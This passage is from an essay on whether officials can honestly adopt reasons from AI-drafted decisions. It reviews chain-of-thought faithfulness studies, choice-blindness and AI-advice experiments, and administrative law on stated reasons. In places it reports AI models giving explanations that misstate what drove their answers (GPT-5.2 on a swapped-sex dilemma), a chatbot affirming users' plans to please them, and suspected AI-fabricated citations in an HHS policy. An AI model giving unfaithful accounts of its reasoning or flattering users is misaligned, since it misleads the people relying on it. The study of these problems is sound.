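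Across 4,834 pairs, the rate of such systematic contradictions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. These rates are low, but the test detects only one kind of unfaithfulness. Arcuschin and colleagues also caution that different wording may lead a model to recall different facts, in which case the reasoning might have produced the answer.

There is better news in Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Five other models predicted the answers of 18 models on 7,000 such cases, with and without the explanations. The score is the share of the possible improvement that an explanation delivers:

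(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it gains 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one a different model wrote for the same answer, which suggests that the model's own explanation contained some information about how it decides.

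However, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men instead of swerving into four women, and justified this by a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas like this, where officials might most want to know why a model made its recommendation.

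Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any readable explanation leaves something out. In their experiments on three small models, hint tests labelled at least 80% of the explanations unfaithful, but many of these passed other tests of whether the reasoning affected the answer. Taking 16 samples instead of one raised the chance that at least one would mention a professor's hint to nearly 90% for one model, but the chance stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in the question's formatting.

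So some of the explanations reported as unfaithful are probably just incomplete. But a referee normally reads one explanation, and it may leave out the factor she most needed to know about. The experiments give her reason to treat a written explanation as a useful clue to how the system works, but not as proof of what drove a particular recommendation.

### A false account of the system can contain a true ground

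Suppose the Nevada tool recommended denying the warehouse worker's claim mainly because most earlier claims from his employer's staff had failed. The draft instead cites the missed shifts and the warning. It is wrong about what produced the recommendation, but it may still describe the case accurately, and the facts it lists may be enough to justify denial. Baker can check those facts without knowing anything about the system, and if they are correct, she can base her decision on them. In the same way, a judge can adopt a lawyer's sound argument as a reason for a ruling even if the lawyer makes it only for the fee.

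An explanation can also be faithful and still give a bad reason, as when it correctly reports that a classifier labeled an animal a wolf because there was snow in the picture. Faithfulness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a reason that a person adopts from an AI to be a good one.

It still matters when a referee decides many claims. Suppose the system tends to recommend denial for workers who testified through an interpreter, and each time the draft cites a real fault, such as a late form. Other workers also sent late forms, but the drafts for their claims recommend payment and don't mention the lateness. Baker checks every ground she reads, finds it true and adopts it. Each denial has a genuine reason, but her decisions as a whole treat one group worse. To notice this, she would have to compare claims or know what was driving the recommendations. She is in Herbert's position,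 since she knows that she is denying claims for late forms but not that she is helping to discriminate.

### What adoption requires

For the draft's grounds to become her own, Baker should do four things before she signs: understand them, check them against the evidence, be ready to decide otherwise if they fail, and be able to answer objections to them.

*Understanding* a ground means knowing why it supports the conclusion and what would weaken it. A referee who can find the written warning but doesn't know why warnings matter might give the same weight to a warning about parking. She doesn't need to know all of misconduct law, but she needs to see that a warning about attendance is relevant because it shows that the worker knew the rule.

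*Checking* has to cover evidence that the draft leaves out. If Baker only confirmed that the log shows three absences, she would miss the phone call. Some grounds are easy to understand but hard to check. Herbert understands the claim that people with April's qualifications soon leave, but nothing in her application could confirm it. If he accepts the pattern because the system found it, without looking at any employment records, he is partly giving a reliance reason.

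*Readiness to decide otherwise* best distinguishes a ground that Baker acts on from one she merely approves of. If one ground fails, she can still deny the claim if she had already judged another to be enough. But if she had no other, searched the file for a replacement, and would have kept searching until she found one, she would be rationalizing, because she would be sticking to her decision on account of the recommendation. This is hard to detect, even for Baker, who may sincerely believe that she would have changed her mind. Her record of rejecting faulty drafts is better evidence than her assurance.

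*Answering objections* is a good test of understanding but too strict a requirement for having a reason. The radiologist who can't say how she spotted a tumour may still have had good grounds, and a referee may forget the details of a case within months. Doyle, if she is clever, could also fluently defend a decision she signed on trust. The ability is still important in its own right for an official who owes an explanation. If the worker asks why the phone call did not excuse him, Baker should be able to answer without asking the AI to write a reply.

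Even if she meets all four conditions, the draft will have influenced which facts she noticed first and perhaps how she read them. But the missed shifts can still be one of her motivating reasons, just as a judge can still have reasons after reading a lawyer's brief.

### Whether it matters where a conclusion came from

Some people would say these conditions don't matter, because a decision is justified if the stated reasons support it, however the person reached it. This view draws on a distinction that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach made in 1938 between the *context of discovery*, how someone comes to an idea, and the *context of justification*, how they show that it is right. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed and pictured a snake biting its own tail, but chemists don't count this against the structure.

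Human judges also often start from the conclusion. The American judge Joseph Hutcheson wrote in 1929 that he decided cases by hunch and then worked to justify the hunch to himself and his critics. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why a referee's hunch shouldn't come from a machine.

This is a good defence of Baker, since it means an AI can supply her conclusion without making her reasons less sound. It is a much weaker defence of Doyle. Chemists accepted Kekulé's structure because it survived testing, whereas Doyle signed a justification that nobody had tested. Her defenders can't rely on an appeal to test it, because some claimants never appeal and courts may defer to the referee on the facts. A referee who writes "I have considered the evidence" is also making a claim about what she did, and good grounds for the outcome can't make that claim true.

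A judge who follows Hutcheson's method starts with a hunch and then looks for law to support it. If he gives up the hunch when he can't find good law for it, the reasons help determine his decision, and he can honestly call them his own. If he would keep the hunch whatever he found, he is rationalizing, and the fact that judges do this doesn't make it a good model for referees.

### Whether AI should meet a higher standard than people

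Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people often demand more transparency from AI than from each other without good reason. People explain their decisions by citing beliefs and aims, not the workings of their brains, and they may be biased or mistaken about what moved them. On this view, the same kind of explanation should usually be enough from an AI system. Baum and colleagues similarly observe that the reasons people give for their actions often only approximate far more complex processes. An unequal standard could also lead to worse decisions for claimants if a department rejects an accurate system for failing a test that its own referees would fail.

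Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. They apply this double standard to areas such as automated transport.

There are good reasons to side with them on systems like Nevada's. People know roughly how other people go wrong. They can guess that a tired referee might skim a file, but they are less likely to guess that a program treats snow as evidence of a wolf. Software is also much easier to test. A department can run the same claim a thousand times with one detail changed, but it can't do that with a referee, who would remember the claim. Since this evidence is so easy to collect, it seems reasonable to ask for it.

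The dispute is about how much a system should reveal, however, and settling it would not change what Baker has to do. Even if AI explanations were as faithful as a typical colleague's, she would still need to open the file before giving the draft's reasons as her own, as she would if a colleague had written it.

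## What experiments show about people's accounts of their decisions

Doyle may sincerely believe that she weighed the attendance log before she signed, and Baker may sincerely believe that she would have rejected a faulty draft. How far to trust their accounts depends on how well people know what influenced their decisions. Psychologists were studying this long before people took advice from chatbots. They usually influence a choice in a way they can measure, then ask the person to explain the choice.

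### Identical stockings

In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to compare four identical pairs of stockings, pick one and say why. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position. They described differences between the pairs instead. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little direct access to the processes behind their choices, and explain those choices by working out what reasons would be plausible.

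The experiment shows that people can overlook something that influenced them, but it doesn't show whether the reasons they gave played any part in their choice. Suppose a shopper handled the pairs from left to right, came to believe the last was softest, and chose it for that reason. The order of the pairs caused this false belief, but softness was still her motivating reason, and she reported it correctly. Another shopper might have reached for the last pair without thinking, come up with softness only when the interviewer asked, and given the same answer. Likewise, a referee who saw "denied" at the top of a draft could overlook its effect on her and still have decided on the facts she cites.

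### The wrong photograph

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published a study in which an experimenter showed people two photographs of faces, asked which they found more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Wu reports that people noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time. In the rest, they explained a choice they had not made. Some said they had chosen the woman because she smiled, or because she had dark hair.

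If the woman they originally chose was fair-haired, they cannot have chosen her for her dark hair. The method, known as *choice blindness*, is stronger than the stocking experiment because it shows people giving a reason that could not have led to their original choice.

The same group also found the effect with jam and moral opinions. In the jam study, most people failed to notice when the experimenters gave them the flavour they had just turned down, even if one was cinnamon-apple and the other grapefruit. In the 2012 study of moral opinions, people rated their agreement with a series of statements on a nine-point scale. The researchers secretly reversed two of the statements but left the ratings in place, so someone who had agreed with a principle now appeared to have agreed with its opposite. People noticed about a third of the reversals of general principles and nearly half of those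 on current issues, and 69% accepted at least one reversed statement. Those who said they held strong moral opinions were no more likely than others to notice the reversals, although politically active people were more likely to notice those on current issues.

Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, ran a computer version with 80 people. Participants moved a cursor to the face they preferred, and when the program showed them the other face, they accepted it 77% of the time. The researchers also made the cursor veer towards the unwanted face, but then showed participants the face they had wanted. Participants rejected that face 59% of the time, and were very confident that they preferred the other one. When neither the cursor nor the face was manipulated, they rejected the face they had chosen less than 2% of the time.

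People seem to work out what they wanted partly from what they appear to have done. Doyle signed a page of findings, which looks like the act of someone who weighed the evidence, so she may conclude that she did weigh it. However, none of these experiments tested signatures, and picking a face is a much smaller decision than denying a claim.

### How much depends on trust

People in a laboratory don't expect the experimenter to cheat. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, tested whether this keeps them from noticing when their choices are switched. In their first experiment, 77 students chose between pairs of faces on a computer. In the seventh, tenth and fourteenth of fifteen trials, the computer showed them the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They explained each choice by clicking a feature such as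 "eyes" or "mouth", or could click "I chose the other card". After the eighth trial, two of the three groups saw a fake error message and went for help. An actor playing a researcher then fixed the problem, either confidently or while admitting that he lacked the skills.

Before the error message, each group noticed between 11% and 15% of the swaps. On the next swap, about 12 of the 27 people who had met the incompetent researcher noticed (44%), compared with about 3 of the 26 who had met the competent one (11%). By the last swap the gap had narrowed to 30% against 15%, which could be chance in groups this small. Two further experiments, which gave people doubts about the laboratory before they started, had results in the same direction.

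Marchant and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Claire Petitmengin's group. People noticed 80% of swaps if they had been given an interview designed to draw out how they had chosen, and 33% if they had not. So the low detection rates come from people who trusted the situation and had no help reflecting on their choices, and they don't show a fixed limit on self-knowledge.

Some participants may notice a swap and keep quiet out of politeness. Vogel and colleagues argue that this cannot explain most of the effect, because several studies have found no link between choice blindness and a person's desire to please. People who have just missed a swap also tend to say they would never miss one. But someone with no particular wish to please can still assume the experimenter is honest, and Marchant and colleagues' results suggest that this assumption matters a great deal.

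The finding is only partly reassuring about officials. If a referee's department has approved a tool and her colleagues speak well of it, then, like the students who met the competent researcher, she has no reason to suspect that the draft misstates what she would have found in the file.

### Whether the reasons are confabulated

Psychologists often describe these explanations as confabulation, meaning that someone who defends the wrong photograph is mistaken about what she chose. Some philosophers think she has instead changed her mind without realizing it. On their view, seeing the photograph presented as her choice gives her a new preference, which she describes correctly when she gives her reasons, and her only mistake is thinking that she had it all along.

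The best evidence for the alternative is that the new preference can last. In a 2018 study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people rated political statements and then received false reports of their own ratings. They accepted about half of these reports. Participants' opinions moved towards the false ratings and were still different a week later. The change was much larger among those who had to explain the false rating than among those who only had to acknowledge it. Opinions hardly changed on statements whose ratings the researchers had not altered. However, Vogel and colleagues found no reliable change in later choices after ordinary face swaps, so the new preference does not always last.

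The alternative reading is a kinder account of someone who made a casual choice. It is less of a defense for an official like Doyle, because reasons she comes to believe after signing are still not why she signed. Strandberg's result also suggests that making her defend the decision could strengthen her belief in it, whether or not it is right. Someone who questions her a week later might then find her entirely convincing.

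### Swapped answers from an AI

Companies often train language models by asking people which of two AI-written answers is better. Wu tested whether people doing this work would notice if someone switched their choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers. For ten of the pairs, they then had to justify their choice on a page that showed one answer, labeled as the one they had selected. Four of those pages showed the answer they had rejected.

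Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none. One participant had preferred an answer that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Justifications for swapped answers were similar in length and timing to justifications for real choices, so a supervisor could not have used either measure to tell them apart.

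People probably missed fewer than the 91% of swaps that went unreported. Wu had AI models classify the responses, and the models counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said that the answer on the page was not the one they had selected. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, including nine who never objected during the task but described it in a questionnaire afterwards. In other cases, the person's justification drew on the answer they had originally chosen, not the one on the page. Participants' preferences may also have been weak, since they agreed with earlier ratings of the same answers only 56% of the time. A person who barely prefers one answer has little reason to notice when it is replaced with another.

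Even so, if a referee feels that a draft is not quite what she concluded but signs it anyway, the recorded reasons will not match her own, just as if she had not noticed the difference. Adler came close to this when she signed a draft that left out the phone call.

### Forgetting which ideas came from the AI

People who knew their reasons when they made a decision may later forget where those reasons came from. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to suggest solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. Each person produced 40 ideas of a few words, half alone and half with a chatbot, then wrote a sentence about each idea, again using the chatbot for half. About a week later, they reread their sentences and said whether each idea and its wording had come from them alone or with the AI's help.

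The researchers' statistical model gives these estimates for how often people identified the source of an idea correctly:

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | The participant | 92.4% |
| The participant | The participant with AI | 64.0% |
| The AI | The participant with AI | 79.3% |
| The AI | The participant | 37.7% |

In the last row, people identified the source correctly only 37.7% of the time, when guessing between the two possible answers would have been right about half the time. They were claiming most of the AI's ideas as their own, not just forgetting where the ideas came from. There was little doubt about the true source, because participants working on ideas with the chatbot could only paste in its text and delete parts of it. Participants also overestimated how many sources they had identified correctly,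 by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

A likely explanation is that the test showed the sentences but not the original ideas. Someone who recognized her own wording would naturally assume that the idea was also hers. Guessing this way would give the right answer when the idea and the wording came from the same source, which fits the higher scores in those rows.

This does not show that the participants' reasons were false. Baker can have denied the claim because of the written warning even if she forgets that the draft drew her attention to it. Forgetting matters if someone later asks her what the AI contributed. It could also make Doyle's account more convincing, especially if she rewrote the draft in her own words before signing. Rewriting puts the AI's ideas in a person's own words, the combination that participants remembered worst, even though it looks like a sign of independent thought.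 A referee would probably do better than the participants on a long, memorable case, and unlike them she could check a saved copy of the draft.

### Moral advice with and without reasons

The experiments described so far involve tricks or lapses of memory, but other researchers have given people AI advice openly and measured how it affected their judgments. In *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked the chatbot whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments sometimes for and sometimes against. They then showed one of these answers to people who had to judge such a case themselves. Some participants knew the advice came from ChatGPT, while others believed it came from a "moral advisor".

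The Decoder's *ChatGPT influences users' judgment more than people think* reports that 1,851 people took the online test, and the published results cover 767 of them. In one dilemma, participants were asked whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five other people. When ChatGPT advised pushing him, 63% thought it was right, compared with 25% when it advised against it. Participants underestimated how much the advice had influenced them, even when they knew a chatbot had written it.

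The chatbot's answers date from December 2022, and later versions identified the dilemma and declined to take sides, so the answers no longer show what AI systems recommend. How people respond to a confident recommendation is less likely to have changed, and the researchers studied that again in a larger experiment.

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) gave 1,269 people the bridge dilemma and removed the supporting argument from half of the advice. If people follow a chatbot because its arguments persuade them, advice without an argument should have had less effect. The table shows the share who thought it right to push the stranger.

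| Apparent source | Form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | With an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | Without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | With an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | Without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Participants found the advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they did not follow it measurably more often. Krügel and colleagues conclude that people welcome advice because it relieves them of a hard choice, and then look for a way to justify having taken it.

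Their evidence for the second half of this claim comes from ratings that people gave after deciding. People who followed ChatGPT's advice attributed less moral authority to their advisor than people who followed the supposed moral advisor did, but they rated the advice itself as more plausible, although the text was identical. The researchers think that people who could not point to their advisor's authority compensated by persuading themselves that the advice was good, which would be rationalization in the sense used here.

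These ratings are consistent with rationalization but do not establish it. The comparison covers only people who followed the advice, and those with little respect for chatbots might have followed it only if it seemed especially plausible. People may also have judged ChatGPT by a lower standard and meant that its answer was plausible for a chatbot.

The main result is more reliable, with two qualifications. First, the researchers counted only people who correctly answered questions about who had advised them and what the advice was. They do not report whether people who ignored the advice failed those questions more often. If so, the experiment would overstate how much advice influences people in general. Second, the best-known argument in the bridge dilemma, that five lives are more than one, is obvious from the dilemma itself. A person who read only a recommendation to push the stranger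 could have thought of that argument herself, and might have had a genuine reason even though nobody gave her one.

### When reasons do make a difference

A smaller experiment gave the opposite result. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) presented 18 moral dilemmas to 165 people in Russia. One group answered alone. Another heard six actors on a video call pose as participants and all give the same answer. Two more groups heard a synthetic voice, prerecorded by the researchers, that they believed belonged to an independent AI system. One of these groups heard only the voice's answer, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral argument. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors and the voice gave answers that most people would reject.

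The voice had considerably more influence when it gave reasons (a standardized difference of 0.80, usually considered large). With reasons, its effect did not differ significantly from that of the six actors, but with only about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real difference.

Participants also wrote down their answers privately. In the group with the actors, 56% of the written answers differed from what the person had just said aloud, compared with 2.6% with the AI that gave reasons. People often agreed with the actors to avoid conflict, whereas those who agreed with the AI seem to have meant it. In an interview afterwards, one of them accepted that the AI had given "something of a hint" but said that the decision had felt entirely like their own.

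The size of the effect is hard to interpret because the scoring is unclear. Venerina and colleagues measured the distance between each person's answers and a baseline taken from the people who answered alone, and treated a smaller distance as more conformity. But they designed the AI's answers to contradict that baseline, so a smaller distance would seem to mean less conformity. They may have described the baseline wrongly, but the result needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

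If both results are sound, repetition may explain the difference. Krügel and colleagues' participants saw one recommendation on one famously difficult question. Venerina and colleagues' participants heard a machine give one objectionable answer after another. In interviews, some of those who heard no reasons dismissed it as badly trained, and one called it a "soulless machine". An argument might have persuaded people who were starting to doubt the adviser, but made little difference to people who had no reason to doubt it. The studies also differed in country, year, and whether people read or heard the advice, so this explanation remains a guess until someone varies these things within one experiment.

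People can also respond to reasons without weighing them. An argument can *persuade* someone, who then accepts the conclusion because of what the argument says, or it can make the adviser seem competent, so that the person *defers* to it more readily. Some of Venerina and colleagues' participants said that the AI had moral principles built into it and knew more about morality than they did, which sounds closer to deference. An experiment could distinguish the two by giving some people good arguments and others bad arguments of similar length and tone. People who weighed the arguments would follow the bad ones less often. Baker would do so and Doyle would not, although a draft with reasons might influence both of them more than a draft without.

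People care about reasons when they choose an adviser. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people compare three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured but justified it by a value that mattered less to them. Another appealed to the value they ranked higher but recommended the opposite option. A third matched them on both. People most often wanted to consult the adviser that shared their values but disagreed about what to do, choosing it 40% of the time. This preference weakened when they imagined giving the advisers tasks. The study did not test whether the advice changed people's minds, so they may still ignore an adviser's reasons once they have them.

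### Advice that left donations unchanged

AI advice does not always change people's decisions. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the question with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The study had 572 participants, including those who gave advice, and the winner's decision involved real money.

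Participants thought the AI's advice was far better than the human advice, and rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person, and £30.40 without advice. None of these differences was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that AI advice makes no difference, because a real drop of a few pounds could produce the same figures. The averages could also be similar if advice led some people to give more and others to give less.

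One explanation is that the AI mostly told people what they wanted to hear. It affirmed the person's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never openly challenged them. When the researchers asked the model directly, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversation it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. In both advice groups, the preference participants stated before the conversation strongly predicted how much they gave.

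The AI was also much more likely than the human advisers to explain its recommendations. Someone could therefore plan to give £20, talk to the AI, and come away with the same plan and several good arguments for it. If she then gave those arguments as her reasons for choosing £20, she would be rationalizing, because she had picked the figure before she heard them. Maier and colleagues did not ask people to justify their donations, so we don't know how many would have done this. But it is a risk for any official who forms a view and then discusses it with an agreeable chatbot. Like Adler, she would have made the decision herself, but the reasons she gave for it might be the chatbot's.

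This result, together with the findings on moral dilemmas, suggests that people are poor judges of how much advice has influenced them. In Krügel and colleagues' first study, the advice influenced participants more than they realized. In the donation study, participants found the AI very convincing but donated about as much as everyone else. An official's impression of whether a draft swayed her is therefore weak evidence.

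### What a test of professionals would need

No published experiment appears to have compared the reasons professionals state for their decisions with what led to those decisions. The people in the studies above were mostly students or volunteers recruited online, with little at stake and no training in giving reasons. An unemployment referee knows the law and may have to defend her decision on appeal. This could make her more careful, but it also gives her more practice in writing a convincing justification.

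A direct test would have to vary the AI's recommendation and the facts of the case separately. Imagine that 400 referees receive the warehouse file. For half of them the file contains the written warning, and for half it does not. Within each half, the draft recommends denial to 100 referees and payment to the other 100. The results might look like this:

| | Draft recommends denial | Draft recommends payment |
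|---|---|---|
| Warning in the file | 80 of 100 deny | 35 of 100 deny |
| No warning in the file | 78 of 100 deny | 33 of 100 deny |

In these invented figures, the recommendation changes the result by 45 percentage points and the warning by 2. If nearly every referee who had the warning and denied the claim cited the warning as a main reason, most of them would be giving a reason that had made little difference. If the two effects were reversed, the same written reasons would be believable.

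This design would show how often referees gave false reasons, but not which referees had done so. It could also be unfair to someone like Baker, who might think the missed shifts sufficient and honestly list the warning as a further ground. The researchers would need to vary the missed shifts as well, and perhaps ask each referee, before she learned the purpose of the study, which grounds she thought sufficient.

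Nevada's trials on old appeals could have supplied some of this evidence, because the department already had the files, the drafts and staff to read them. But the test in its contract was whether state workers judged the drafts correct, which doesn't show why a referee would sign one.

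## Legal duties that test the written reasons

A court reviewing Doyle's decision can't run an experiment on her, so it relies on the page she signed, the file and the lawyers' arguments. Judges rarely make officials testify about what they were thinking. In much of administrative law, which governs the decisions of public bodies, they therefore examine the written reasons. They ask whether the stated grounds are lawful, supported by the evidence and sufficient for the result, and usually assume that the official acted on them.

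### The grounds an agency gave at the time

The main American rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, a 1943 Supreme Court case. The managers of a utility holding company had bought some of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering plans to reorganize the company. The Commission refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders. It based the refusal on rules about managers' duties that it thought courts had already established.

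The Supreme Court found that those rules did not go that far. The Commission's lawyers argued that its experience with reorganizations also justified the order, but the Court would not uphold it on a ground the Commission had not relied on when it made the decision. The case went back to the Commission, which reached the same result, this time for reasons drawn from its experience. In 1947 the Court upheld the second order.

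The managers therefore lost the case even though they had won an argument about the Commission's reasons. A sceptic might say that the Commission was rationalizing, keeping its conclusion and looking for a better justification. The Court did not investigate this and found it enough that the Commission had adopted the new reasons in a new decision.

Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in 1943 that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency based it on. Judges look for those grounds in the agency's record, so in practice a ground normally counts if the agency stated it in time, even though Frankfurter's wording suggests a test of motivating reasons.

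### A rational connection between facts and choice

Reasons given on time can still be bad. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision by the federal road safety agency to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The agency had learned that manufacturers planned to fit nearly all cars with detachable automatic belts, and it doubted that these would save many lives. The Court said this doubt might justify no longer accepting detachable belts, but the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags.

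According to *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The Court listed four ways to fail:

- relying on factors that Congress did not intend the agency to consider
- entirely failing to consider an important aspect of the problem
- giving an explanation that contradicts the evidence
- reaching a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion

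These rules bind federal agencies, and Nevada's unemployment appeals fall under state law. But suppose a federal court applied them to the warehouse case. If the AI had invented the written warning, the explanation would contradict the evidence. If the decision did not address the supervisor's phone call, the court could find that the referee had failed to consider an important aspect of the case.

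Judges mostly rely on the text of the decision and the record to decide whether a referee "failed to consider" something, even though the phrase sounds like it describes the referee's mind. An AI draft might include the sentence "The claimant's account of a phone call is not credible, because he could not say who called or when." If that accurately summarizes his testimony, the decision probably passes on this point, even if Doyle never read the sentence.

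### Who offers the reasons, and when

American courts generally refuse to uphold an agency's decision on the basis of reasons it offers only afterwards, which lawyers call *post hoc rationalizations*. The rule covers reasons from agency officials as well as from their lawyers. In 2017 the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security decided to end a programme that protected from deportation people who had been brought to the United States as children. Nine months later her successor issued a memo with additional reasons. In 2020 the Supreme Court refused to consider the additional reasons. The department could explain its original reasons more fully or make a new decision, but it couldn't add new reasons to the old decision.

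This bar is sensible because it gives the affected person a fixed set of grounds to answer and stops an agency from deciding first and leaving the explanation to its lawyers. But it is narrower than the everyday meaning of "rationalization", because it allows a justification that an official invents after reaching a conclusion, as long as the two are issued together.

An AI-drafted statement can easily meet this deadline, because the reasons are ready before the referee signs. They also count as the agency's own reasons, because an agency adopts a text when an authorized official issues it. Courts have long accepted this for decisions that junior staff draft.

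Suppose instead that Adler, who did weigh the evidence, sent the worker a denial without reasons and wrote her reasons down only after he sued. A court applying the federal rule would normally refuse to uphold the denial on those reasons, even though she had based her decision on them. It could accept Doyle's reasons, which came with the denial but played no part in the decision. Judges sometimes examine whether a stated reason is a pretext, but they treat this as an exception.

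### The invented studies in Hennepin County v. HHS

In August 2026 a federal judge applied these rules to reasons that an AI may have helped to write. Congress had set aside $101 million for programs to reduce teenage pregnancy. Most of the grant money was for repeating programs that rigorous evaluations had shown to be effective. In June the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications on new terms that required programs to teach abstinence and "body literacy", a loosely defined idea about how a healthy body functions. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants. Two counties and two non-profit organizations sued.

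In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (19 August 2026), Judge Christopher Cooper noted that HHS had supported body literacy with studies that seemed not to exist or not to support its claims. According to a declaration that the plaintiffs filed and the judge quoted, two of the seven articles HHS cited appeared to be completely made up. Three others had not appeared in the journals HHS named, although different journals had published articles with similar titles.

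Cooper called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but he inferred this from the pattern of errors and did not find as a fact that HHS had used AI. The Techdirt headline *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) therefore goes further than the ruling. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) describes the citations only as suspected AI output. The inference is reasonable, since language models often produce realistic references to articles that don't exist, but no public evidence appears to have confirmed it.

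Confirmation would probably not have changed the result. An agency can't support a policy with studies that don't exist, whether a chatbot or a person supplied them. The citations were a small part of the ruling. HHS had acknowledged a near absence of standards for teaching body literacy, yet it required the subject even in programs that were supposed to repeat proven methods. It offered no evidence for requiring abstinence education everywhere. It also cut grants from five years to two without addressing its earlier view that shorter grants gave organizations too little time. For these and other reasons, Cooper found that the policy was likely "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision that fails the *State Farm* test.

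Cooper also applied the rule against late reasons. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all the programming had to cover abstinence or body literacy, and that grantees could discuss teenage sex in ways that suited the audience's age. Cooper thought these qualifications might be sensible, but he refused to count them because the lawyer, not HHS, had proposed them.

The ruling is preliminary, and Cooper made it without the full administrative record. His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred HHS from applying the new policy while the case continues. It did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether his court had the power to do so. NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026) reported that about $100 million was still unspent with less than a week left in the budget year. Showing that an agency's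 reasons are bad may therefore bring the affected organizations little immediate help.

HHS had lost a related case in October 2025, when another judge found that it had given no reasoned explanation for an earlier notice. An agency in that position has an incentive to offer more reasons the next time, as the Commission did after *Chenery*, and AI makes reasons easy to produce. Nobody has shown that the seven citations came about this way. But if an official had asked a better tool for support and pasted in, unread, seven real studies that favoured the policy, the plaintiffs would have had much less to attack in the citations, even though the official would have been no more involved in forming the reasons.

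### The duty to give reasons in the European Union

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the obligation to give reasons part of the right to good administration. These provisions apply to EU institutions and agencies, while national authorities mostly follow national law.

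The EU's Court of Justice requires an institution's statement of reasons to be clear enough for the affected person to know why it acted and for judges to review the decision. Under the Court's approach, a clearly stated but mistaken ground satisfies the duty to give reasons, though judges can still annul the decision because of the mistake. As in the United States, the reasons should normally come with the decision, and an institution usually can't provide them for the first time in court.

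In *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, Fink and Finck ask whether this duty still works when EU bodies use AI to inform their decisions. They conclude that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several things unclear, and that neither EU data-protection law nor the AI Act, then a draft, fills the gaps.

Suppose an EU agency's AI system gives a research proposal 62 points out of 100, and the agency funds only proposals with at least 70. A rejection letter that reported only the score would give the applicant the result of the assessment but not the reasoning. The official therefore looks through the proposal for a weakness, finds an unrealistic budget, and cites it. The letter now looks adequate, but it is less clear whether she must also mention the score, which led her to reject the proposal before she had looked at the budget.

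Some national laws come closer to requiring genuine reasons. German law requires an authority to state the main factual and legal grounds that moved it to decide, and Danish law requires the explanation to be truthful. Doyle's decision would seem to break both rules, but this would be hard to prove from the document alone. German law is also less strict about timing than *Chenery*, since an authority can often supply missing reasons during a court case.

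### The administrative Turing test

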